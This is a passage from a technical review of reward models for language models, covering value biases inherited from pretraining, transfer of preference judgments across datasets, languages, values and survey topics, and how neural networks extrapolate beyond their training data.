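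Some oddities in these rankings do not come from the language model. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, although the question asked for something good. Christian and colleagues suspect the preference data, because such words appear disproportionately often in answers that judges rejected. Tests by Alizadeh and colleagues are consistent with this. On statements about the human rights of 213 groups, chat models made errors 9.85% of the time, while the labels that the search found in raw pretrained models were wrong only 4.1% of the time. The pretrained models contained less biased judgments, even if their direct answers did not show them.

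A bias towards common words looks more like an inheritance from the language model. Eight of the ten reward models scored more frequent words higher, and five still did after the researchers allowed for positive words being more common. A word's frequency has no bearing on whether it names the greatest thing ever, but a language model learns word frequencies in pretraining.

The ten models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated it in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used psychologists' word lists for agency (individual goals, such as success, ability and freedom) and communion (relationships, such as love, family and friendship). They put 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing, to the same ten models.

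When scoring answers to a question about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the four Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect a value. The difference is one of degree, since the top ten answers of a Llama-based model still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). Those of a Gemma-based model included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also ranked authority words higher, but they did so for both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a tendency to favour certain words than a value.

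The split between agency and communion already appeared in the probabilities that pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to the words, before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues also applied a version of the implicit-reward formula to pairs of language models. They treated Llama as if it were Gemma after further training and calculated what reward would have produced the change. "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings, which covered models from one billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

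To test whether preference data would remove the difference, they trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from one dataset, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the source of the data had little effect but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs.

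Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to write text. This may also preserve its biases, so the result may not apply to standard training.

Christian and colleagues leave open how the values pass from the language model to the reward model. Part of the explanation may be that few preference pairs involve a choice between freedom and love. If the judgments hardly constrain that choice, the inherited representation determines it. Single words are an artificial test, but longer answers that the researchers constructed to score very high or very low showed similar patterns.

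### When different kinds of good run together

Inheritance can also distort a clear judgment. If a language model represents two qualities along overlapping directions, the update formula implies that rewarding one will also reward the other. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested for such overlap between moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very good, each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. In another set, they paired the same actions with an unrelated object, such as a watch, at four different prices.

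People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two, but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar and a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. The model's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and at only about 0.3 with the price of the object.

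Morality distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but their moral ratings closely matched people's and barely responded to grammar or price. Reversing the moral direction inside Qwen2.5 7B while it rated prices raised the correlation with real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which is good evidence that moral content was interfering. Raw pretrained models showed the overlap too, so later training can't be its only source. The overlap isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3 32B kept grammar almost entirely separate from morality, although all three mixed morality into economic value.

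Cho and colleagues studied language models but did not train reward models on them. The overlap also varied between layers, and for prices it changed sign. A standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, reads only the final layer at the last token of the answer. It is therefore uncertain how far entanglement distorts actual rewards. The risk is that judges who prefer well-written answers could unintentionally teach a reward model to favour virtuous subject matter and mark down a well-written account of a crime.

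### When the inherited similarities match people's

Whether inheritance helps or distorts depends largely on whether the language model groups cases as people would. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this. People rated 50 short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 20 ratings for each. Other people judged how similar the actions were, and the researchers obtained similarity scores for the same actions from a range of language models. Representational alignment is the rank correlation between a model's similarity scores and people's.

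A simple learning program then had to discover which actions people value. In each of 1,000 rounds it chose one of several actions and received a noisy version of that action's rating, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. It could choose from only 25 of the 50 actions, and it used one language model's similarity scores to predict the ratings of actions it had not tried. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. The predictions have the form

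$$\hat y_{\text{new}}=K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ holds the ratings of the judged actions, $K$ the similarities among those actions, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new ones. As in the sum over training pairs above, old judgments reach new cases only through similarity.

The table shows the correlation between representational alignment and the average rating of the actions the program chose from the 25 unseen actions. The second column uses alignment over all pairs of actions, and the third uses only pairs of one judged and one unseen action.

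| Value | All pairs | Judged–new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, programs generalised better when their similarities were closer to people's. The similarities between judged cases and new ones mattered most, as the researchers had predicted mathematically, because errors in them directly affect the prediction.

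Language models that group actions as people do may also be better in other ways, so these correlations alone don't establish a cause. Two further experiments give stronger evidence. Gradually blending people's similarity scores into each model's own improved the results for every model. When the task was to find long descriptions instead of good actions, similarity scores based on length worked better than people's, so human-like similarity helps with human values in particular, not with every task.

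Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarities by varying amounts in more than 2,300 simulated runs. When the similarities fell below a certain level of alignment, the program did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately. A reward model built on a language model that groups cases wrongly could likewise extend a correct judgment to the wrong cases.

Difficulty was the only one of the ten values for which human-like similarities had no statistically significant benefit on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because how hard an action seems depends on the person's abilities. They suggest testing whether matching the similarities to those of one particular person would help with such judgments.

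## Transfer between domains, languages and values

If a reward model scores new cases by their similarity to cases people have already judged, it should be less accurate when the new cases come from another dataset or language, or depend on a value that those judgments didn't cover. Researchers measure this loss of accuracy by training a model on only one kind of case and testing it on another. Most tests across datasets and languages use reward models, but the evidence on values and survey topics comes from language models that answer questions themselves.

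### From one preference dataset to another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives the preference accuracy of reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on the original labels of one helpfulness dataset.

| Trained on | Anthropic Helpful test | HelpSteer3 test | UltraFeedback test |
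|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

Each column reports scores on one test, so differences in noise between the datasets can't distort comparisons within a column. On every test, the model trained on the matching dataset did best, and the other two scored 4 to 12 points lower.

The harmlessness results were less regular. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test, the model trained on that dataset reached 89.3%, while models trained on the other two reached 92.6% and 96.5%. Reward models built on Qwen3-8B showed the same reversal, so training on a dataset's own pairs does not always give the best score on its test. Across both model families, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

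The datasets differ in several ways. The average HelpSteer3 prompt has 565 tokens, against 162 for Anthropic Helpful. The preferences in Anthropic's data come from people, while UltraFeedback's come from ratings by GPT-4. The losses could therefore come from unfamiliar text, from shortcuts that stop working, or from judges who wanted something different. Le and colleagues say that their design can't separate such causes.

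The study's main subject was weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small reward model learned from half of a dataset and labelled the other half with probabilities. A larger student model then learned from those labels alone.

On average, the student scored 1.2 points higher than its teacher on the dataset they had both trained on and 2.4 points higher on the other datasets, where it did better in 22 of 24 tests. Despite the paper's title, the student therefore usually kept its advantage on other datasets, but its accuracy often fell. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, which is little better than guessing.

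On datasets they had not trained on, students scored 6.4 points below strong models trained on those datasets' original labels. Le and colleagues attribute 5.2 of these points to the change of dataset, which lowers accuracy even with original labels, and about 1.2 to the weak labels. Students trained on a different dataset were also worse at picking the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The student trained on UltraFeedback succeeded 53.6% of the time and those trained on the other two datasets about 45%, compared with 25% for guessing.

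The proposed remedy penalises the student for moving its internal representations of the answers away from those of the original language model. This cut the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to about 5.5 points, mostly by removing the part caused by the weak labels. When the Llama student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the penalty raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as that of the model trained on the original labels.

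The improvement suggests that training on narrow labels can damage useful features inherited from the language model. But the same remedy lowered Qwen's accuracy on the same transfer from 59.4% to 56.8%, so keeping those features is not always enough. Stronger penalties did worse than a mild one, presumably because the student still has to learn from the judgments.

### Reasoning before scoring

A reward model might transfer better if it reasoned about the answers before scoring them. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs built on the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained on the same data. A scalar reward model is the standard kind, while a generative one writes an evaluation of the answers and then gives each a score in text.

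The paper's proposed design, LatentRM, combines the two. It generates an evaluation, and an output layer then computes the rewards from the network's representation of the answers and the evaluation together. Training favours evaluations that make the correct ranking more probable.

The table compares them on new examples from the training datasets and on two outside benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content when style is misleading. PPE Correctness tests whether it can identify correct answers to hard questions.

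| Reward model | Familiar data (rank correlation) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.67 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before training | 0.50 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative, after training | 0.59 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.71 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The scalar model ranked familiar cases better than the trained generative model but scored 5.6 points lower on RM-Bench. Most of the gap came from mathematics, where it scored 71.1% and the generative model scored 90.9%. The two models scored within two points of each other on code, and the scalar model was slightly ahead on safety. On the pairs where style was most misleading, the scalar model scored 61.6% and the generative model 75.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that scalar models overfit to superficial cues.

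Reasoning did not guarantee transfer. On PPE Correctness, the trained generative model did worse than the scalar model and worse than it had before training. LatentRM did best on both benchmarks. A simpler hybrid, which used separate training goals for the evaluation and the score, scored within about a point of LatentRM, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining reasoning with a numerical output.

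The comparison has two weaknesses. The models that reason are given all the candidate answers together, while the scalar model scores each answer alone, so some of their advantage may come from being able to compare. The results also come from a single training run per design. The largest gains were on questions with a correct answer, where working through the problem can expose a mistake. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the trained generative model scored only three points higher than the scalar one. Neither benchmark tests contested values.

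### From one language to another

Most preference data is in English, so developers would like to use English judgments for models in other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) tested this kind of transfer by using a reward model trained in one language to improve a language model that writes in another. It covered summarisation and open-ended dialogue, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Human judges compared the results with those of the original model in the target language, and the reward model from the other language helped consistently.

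*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports that reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average in the languages tested than models trained on preferences in the target language. This may be because the underlying language models have seen far more English and represent it better.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) isolates the effect of language by machine-translating existing comparisons into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The comparisons are between answers to questions about law, science and simple explanations. The base language model ranked the translated answers correctly only 51% to 60% of the time, so nearly all of a reward model's skill on this test must come from the English judgments.

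Training data in other languages seems to help. *mR3* (2025) describes reward models that learned from data in many languages and reason before judging. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 85.0% on a set of English and multilingual benchmarks, 4.2 points above a multilingual reward model more than three times its size. The researchers credit the multilingual data.

How developers mix languages in training also affects performance. *CroCo* (2026) trained language models on pairs whose chosen and rejected answers were in different languages. Putting the prompt in the language of the rejected answer instead of the chosen one lowered performance in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

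Translated comparisons are a limited test of transfer because they keep the original labels. A reward model that perfectly reproduces English speakers' preferences in Hindi would score 100%, even if Hindi speakers don't share those preferences. Testing whether preferences are shared across languages requires judgments from speakers of each language.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, ran such a test on 13 open language models, though not on reward models. One of their benchmarks contains moral verdicts collected separately from speakers of six languages. The models' average F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

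The models therefore matched English speakers' verdicts in English much better than they matched Hindi speakers' verdicts in Hindi. They may have applied English speakers' values in Hindi, or they may have failed to do the task at all. If "permissible" and "not permissible" were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 and always giving the same verdict would score about 0.33. Either way, good results on translated chat comparisons do not show that a model can predict moral judgments in the same language.

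Farid and colleagues also examined the best-performing model's explanations. These relied mainly on consequences in five of the six languages, but duty was more prominent in Hindi. A reward model built on such a language model could inherit this tendency to judge by consequences in most of these languages.

### From one value to another

Judgments about one value can also change how a model treats another value that nobody judged. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this across 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These values include giving honest feedback on creative work and answering without unrequested moralising.

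The researchers trained language models rather than separate reward models. For each of 49 values, they trained a fresh copy of a model on only 4,000 public preference pairs in which one answer clearly served the value better. They excluded the other 17 values because too few pairs involved them. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself and makes it an implicit reward model of the kind Razin and colleagues studied. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned from example answers that followed the value.

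They then tested every model on all 66 values, using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another language model scored how far each action supported the value in question. Let $a$ be the average score for value $v_2$ before training, and $a'$ the score after training on value $v_1$. The effect of $v_1$ on $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

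The full results form a table with 49 rows and 66 columns. Suppose a model's score for avoiding moralising is 0.6. If training it to give honest feedback raises this score to 0.7, the table entry is $0.1/0.4=0.25$, because the training closed a quarter of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If the score falls to 0.45, the entry is $-0.15/0.6=-0.25$, because the score fell by a quarter.

Training usually worked for the intended value, closing 26% to 42% of the gap on average, depending on the model and method, but it also had large side effects. For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33, while effects on other values had an average size of 0.18. The worst effect was −0.79, meaning one value lost 79% of its earlier support.

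The pattern of side effects depended more on the training method than on the model. Across four language models from two developers, the rank correlation between the models' tables of side effects was 0.87 or higher when the training method was the same. The correlation between DPO and training on examples was only 0.58 to 0.69, even within a single model.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the effects in the table before any training. They represented each value in several ways, measured the similarity between each pair of values, and correlated it with the effects. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05. The best methods used the model's hidden representations and reached 0.45. One of these methods represents each value with a persona vector, which is the average hidden representation of answers that support the value minus the average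 for answers that oppose it.

No similarity score could have predicted the table perfectly, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. This asymmetry limits the correlation to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is well below that limit and accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects. Similarity is useful for flagging likely side effects but can't replace testing for them.

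There is a reason to expect the same in reward models. By the update formula of Razin and colleagues, if the language model stays fixed, one training step on a pair that tests value 1 changes the reward gap in a pair that tests value 2 by about

$$\eta\,g\,\langle \Delta h_2,\Delta h_1\rangle$$

where $\Delta h$ is the representation of the better answer minus that of the worse one. Over many pairs, with $g$ roughly constant, the average change depends on the inner product of two average differences. A persona vector is an average difference of this kind, though it comes from a middle layer, whereas a reward model reads the final one.

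The effects may differ in size when a reward model ranks other models' answers, because Liu and colleagues measured which actions a model takes. Razin and colleagues also found that implicit and explicit reward models generalise differently from the same pairs. Because each scenario sets two values against each other, a value's score can also fall because training has strengthened the opposing value. Language models chose the training pairs and scored the results, so the table shows how values are related as language models interpret them, which may not match how they are related in people's own judgments.

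### From one survey topic to another

Surveys record how people's opinions on different topics go together. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2 1B, to predict the share of respondents who chose each option in American opinion surveys. Jo measured error with Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of the predicted probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to match the real split. On new questions from the same mix of topics, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13.

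Jo then trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. With one exception, training on any topic brought the model's answers on every other topic closer to people's. The gains were largest when the model was trained on COVID-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and when it was trained on technology and tested on the culture surrounding it.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with opinions. Adjusting how evenly the original model spread its probability over the options, with one setting for all questions, reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, and training on any topic could teach the same correction. Jo compared the topic-trained models with the unadjusted original, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this correction. The differences between topics are better evidence that opinions carried over, since there is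 no obvious reason a general correction would help more on questions about trust than on questions about religion.

Training on the surveys also lowered the model's accuracy on nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over the letters A, B and C made the model worse at questions with one right answer.

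A second model learned to predict the short answers people give on the game show *Family Feud*. It improved on MMLU but got worse at creative writing, cutting off about one story in three and telling jokes without their punchlines. Jo suggests its replies got shorter probably because the training taught it to stop early. Narrow training could alter shared features in a reward model in the same way and change its scores on unrelated prompts.

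### Wording and meaning

Good transfer requires a model to give the same verdict when only the wording changes and a different one when the meaning changes. The paraphrase tests by Razin and colleagues checked only the first ability. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) checks the second by rewriting each of 30 short moral scenarios so that the words stay nearly the same but the meaning changes. In one original scenario, a person cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and in the rewritten version the person does it to shave him.

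People and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated how moral different actions were. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the person paid off debts before buying food for their children, the average fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. People also disagreed widely about the second version, with a standard deviation of 2.34, while the model's ratings hardly varied (0.06).

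This is one striking item from a test of an old model, and GPT-4o-mini is not a reward model. But a reward model could easily make the same mistake if its language model represents the two versions almost identically.

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite difficulty, in which situations with little in common fall under the same moral principle. In one of their datasets, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother both count as violations of authority. They trained BERT, an early language model, to name the principle at stake. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples hardly improved accuracy on new cases. Accuracy approached 100% on a comparison task, judging whether a film review is positive or negative.

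The researchers also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, to give moral verdicts. For each new situation, they checked whether the model assigned higher probability to the verdicts of similar training cases than to those of less similar ones. The models did so in at least 97% of situations. The researchers conclude that the models generalise from similarities in the text, not from the underlying principle.

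The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Wynn and colleagues' experiment showed that relying on similar cases works well if the model treats the same cases as similar that people do. Training the models to name the principle before giving a verdict or a rule improved their results and made them less dependent on similarly worded examples. But in three of four comparisons, the training cases they relied on were no more likely to share a principle with the new situation.

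## How neural networks behave outside their training data

A model that relies on similar training cases has little basis for judging a new case that resembles none of them, but a reward model still gives such a case a score. In some studies of other networks, the output grows linearly as inputs move away from the training data, while in others it drifts towards a constant. Most of these studies use networks much smaller and simpler than a reward model, so applying their findings to rewards takes some inference.

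### Two functions that agree on the data

The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine function is

$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}$$

The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine around 0 differs from the sine by at most 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9, and at $3\pi$ the polynomial is about 796. Slightly noisy measurements taken between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ fit both functions, so we can't tell from them which one is correct outside that interval.

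Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a number on this. Suppose two functions differ by $\varepsilon$ on the training interval (as a root mean square), and there are $n$ measurements with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Any method for telling the functions apart will then, for at least one of them, be right with probability no higher than

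$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. For the sine and its polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0015. With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 measurements, the limit is about 59%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 50,000 measurements. Checking predictions on held-out data from the same interval is subject to the same limit.

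Without noise, the two functions can in principle be told apart, but a trained network may follow neither. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on exact values of the sine. Its error was 0.3% inside the training interval and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. An identical network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead of $x$ had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Every point beyond $\pi$ has the same sine and cosine as some point inside the training interval, so the second network only had to interpolate.

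The features supplied information the data lacked, but they help only if they are correct. If the polynomial had been the true function, the network with periodic features would have been wrong by 99.8%. Features that are only partly correct are hard to detect. In another experiment, periodic features with a 10% error in their frequency produced slightly less error than the exact features inside the training data, but about 30 times as much outside it. Supplying exact features for only some of four interacting inputs was worse than supplying none.

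Pretraining can have the same effect as a choice of features. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, values from the inner interval. Its forecasts stayed within 10% of the sine whether the values came from the sine or from the polynomial, so the continuation depended on what it had learned in pretraining. Similarly, much of a reward model's behaviour on new cases comes from its language model. Razin and colleagues prove that explicit and implicit reward models can both fit the same comparisons perfectly. The explicit one can still rank answers made of words absent from those comparisons, because it scores answers using their hidden representations.

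### Straight lines beyond the data

The best-understood case is a network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$, so that it equals $tv$ with $t$ growing. A unit in the first layer then computes

$$\max\big(0,\;t\,(w\cdot v)+b\big)$$

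Once $t$ is large enough, the expression inside the brackets keeps the same sign, so the unit either stays at zero or changes linearly with $t$. The next layer's inputs then also change linearly, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn, and eventually the whole network's output changes linearly with $t$.

This argument doesn't show how far outside the training data the output becomes a straight line. Xu and colleagues prove that for a two-layer network the slope approaches its final value with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths, the output became almost exactly straight just outside the training data, so the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root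 functions.

These networks handle linear targets much better, but the training data must still cover enough directions. Any $d$ independent examples determine a purely linear function of $d$ inputs. A ReLU network needs more because its slope can change. For example, suppose the network computes $a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x)$ and the target is $2x$. Examples with positive $x$ show that $a=2$ but don't constrain $b$, which determines the output for negative $x$.

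In the idealised regime, Xu and colleagues prove that $2d$ examples are enough if they lie along $d$ perpendicular directions and the $d$ opposite ones. Enough randomly drawn examples also work if their distribution covers every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors outside the training data grew when one input never varied during training or when some inputs took only one sign. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason misleading correlations do harm. If camels appear only in deserts, the training images lack the direction that separates camels from sand. Preference data has the same kind of gap if every detailed answer is also polite.

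### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best constant guess, meaning the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{c}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(c,y_i)$$

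For squared error this is the average training label. For classification it is the share of each class in the training data.

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of objects. Seven of the datasets contained images, and the eighth contained Amazon reviews, which they gave to DistilBERT, a small language model. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant.

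Some of the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty, and their predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs. Shrinking outputs would not explain that rise, though in classification they could look like drift towards a constant, because shrinking alone would make the predicted probabilities more even across classes.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Inside the network, training inputs vary mostly along a few directions, and the weights come to line up with them. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. In the networks they examined, those constants together gave roughly the best constant guess. They measured this on image networks and proved parts of it for simplified ReLU networks. They also found exceptions, including images designed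 to fool the network, and say nobody yet knows when the drift can be relied on.

The drift towards a constant prediction can make a system more cautious if the constant favours a cautious answer. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for choosing each of ten labels or abstaining. A correct label earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. A random guess earns $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$ on average, so the constant favours abstaining. The system abstained more often as the images got noisier, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained.

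Straight-line growth and drift towards a constant are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues consider inputs that grow without limit in one direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image contained while keeping its pixel values in their usual range. A model with output $2x_1+0.5$ can show both effects. Suppose its training inputs lie near $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ equally often, so that its training outputs are about 6.5 and −5.5, with an average of 0.5. Of two inputs unlike the training data, $(30,0)$ gives 60.5, far above any training output, while $(0,3)$ gives 0.5, the training average.

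### What the two patterns would mean for a reward

The reward is $\langle u,h\rangle$, the inner product of a list of weights $u$ and the hidden representation $h$. If $h$ moves a distance $c$ in the direction of $u$, the reward rises by $c\lVert u\rVert$, and the formula sets no upper limit. When one answer's reward is 10 higher than another's, the predicted probability of choosing it is already above 99.99%. This is inferred from the formula alone, and real answers may not produce such representations.

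However, language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale a list of internal numbers to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that one such layer keeps an infinitely wide, fully connected network's predictions bounded for every input. If normalisation fixes the length of $h$ just before the reward is computed, the reward can't exceed $\lVert u\rVert\lVert h\rVert$.

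Even when a reward model's output is bounded, its maximum may be far above ordinary scores. In 4,096 dimensions, a representation pointing in a random direction would typically get a reward about 1/64 as large as the maximum. Real representations aren't random, so the gap for them may differ.

Drift towards a constant reward would have a milder effect on comparisons. Preference training uses only reward differences, so the best guess that ignores the answers gives them all the same reward. The model then predicts that either answer is equally likely to be chosen, which is reasonable when both are unfamiliar. If only one is unfamiliar, it gets the default reward, whose level the comparisons do not determine. If that default is 0 and two familiar answers score −1 and −2, best-of-n selection would pick the unfamiliar answer, although nothing in the judgments supports it.

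It is also unclear whether the cause Kang and colleagues propose operates in a reward model. Normalisation would restore the length of a weakened representation, so the reward would settle at a constant only if the representation also turned away from $u$. But DistilBERT also has normalisation layers, and its predictions still drifted towards a constant.

### Direct tests on reward models

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on comparisons between summaries. They machine-translated the English prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy.

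| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Changing the answers hurt performance much more than changing the prompt. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Confidence dropped sharply after many changes, and the model was then better calibrated than on the original English.

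The falling confidence fits a drift towards equal rewards, but if random changes turn both summaries into nonsense, a predicted probability of one half may be correct. LeVine and colleagues accept that the original labels may no longer apply at that point and that random word changes don't represent real shifts. Translation, the more realistic change, produced the same kind of overconfidence as small random changes.

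Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a reward model predicts by default. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to predict 1 for correct answers to factual questions and 0 for incorrect ones. For questions on subjects the language model knew, half the training answers were correct. For questions beyond its knowledge, the researchers used only correct answers in one version and only incorrect answers in the other.

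As test questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0. The default prediction therefore came from the unfamiliar training examples rather than the average over all training examples. This is probably because the language model has no useful knowledge about the unfamiliar examples, so it minimises training loss by learning a single guess for all unfamiliar inputs. A developer can choose that guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues built reward models that avoid overrating unfamiliar claims, and reinforcement learning with these models produced more factual biographies and plot summaries.

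These reward models were trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, which fixed the absolute level of their scores. Bradley-Terry training does not fix that level, so the result may not apply directly to models trained that way. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so they counted as interpolation under the support definition, even though they were unfamiliar to the language model.

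*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an exception to the drift to the middle, in which a reward model gave a long, wrong answer to a mathematics problem a score in the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it scored. A separate measure of familiarity marked the answer as unlike the training data, probably because the answer ignored the required format. The case shows that an unfamiliar answer can match or exceed the highest ordinary scores, but it was chosen as an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens.

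### Why the results don't add up to a theory

A common explanation for why extrapolation is poorly understood is that data can't determine how a function continues. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They combined parts of different depths in one network to widen its range of possible continuations. Outside the training data, its mean squared error on the sine function fell from 1.172 to 0.082, but its error on the hyperbolic tangent rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. Any built-in preference between continuations will suit some targets better than others.

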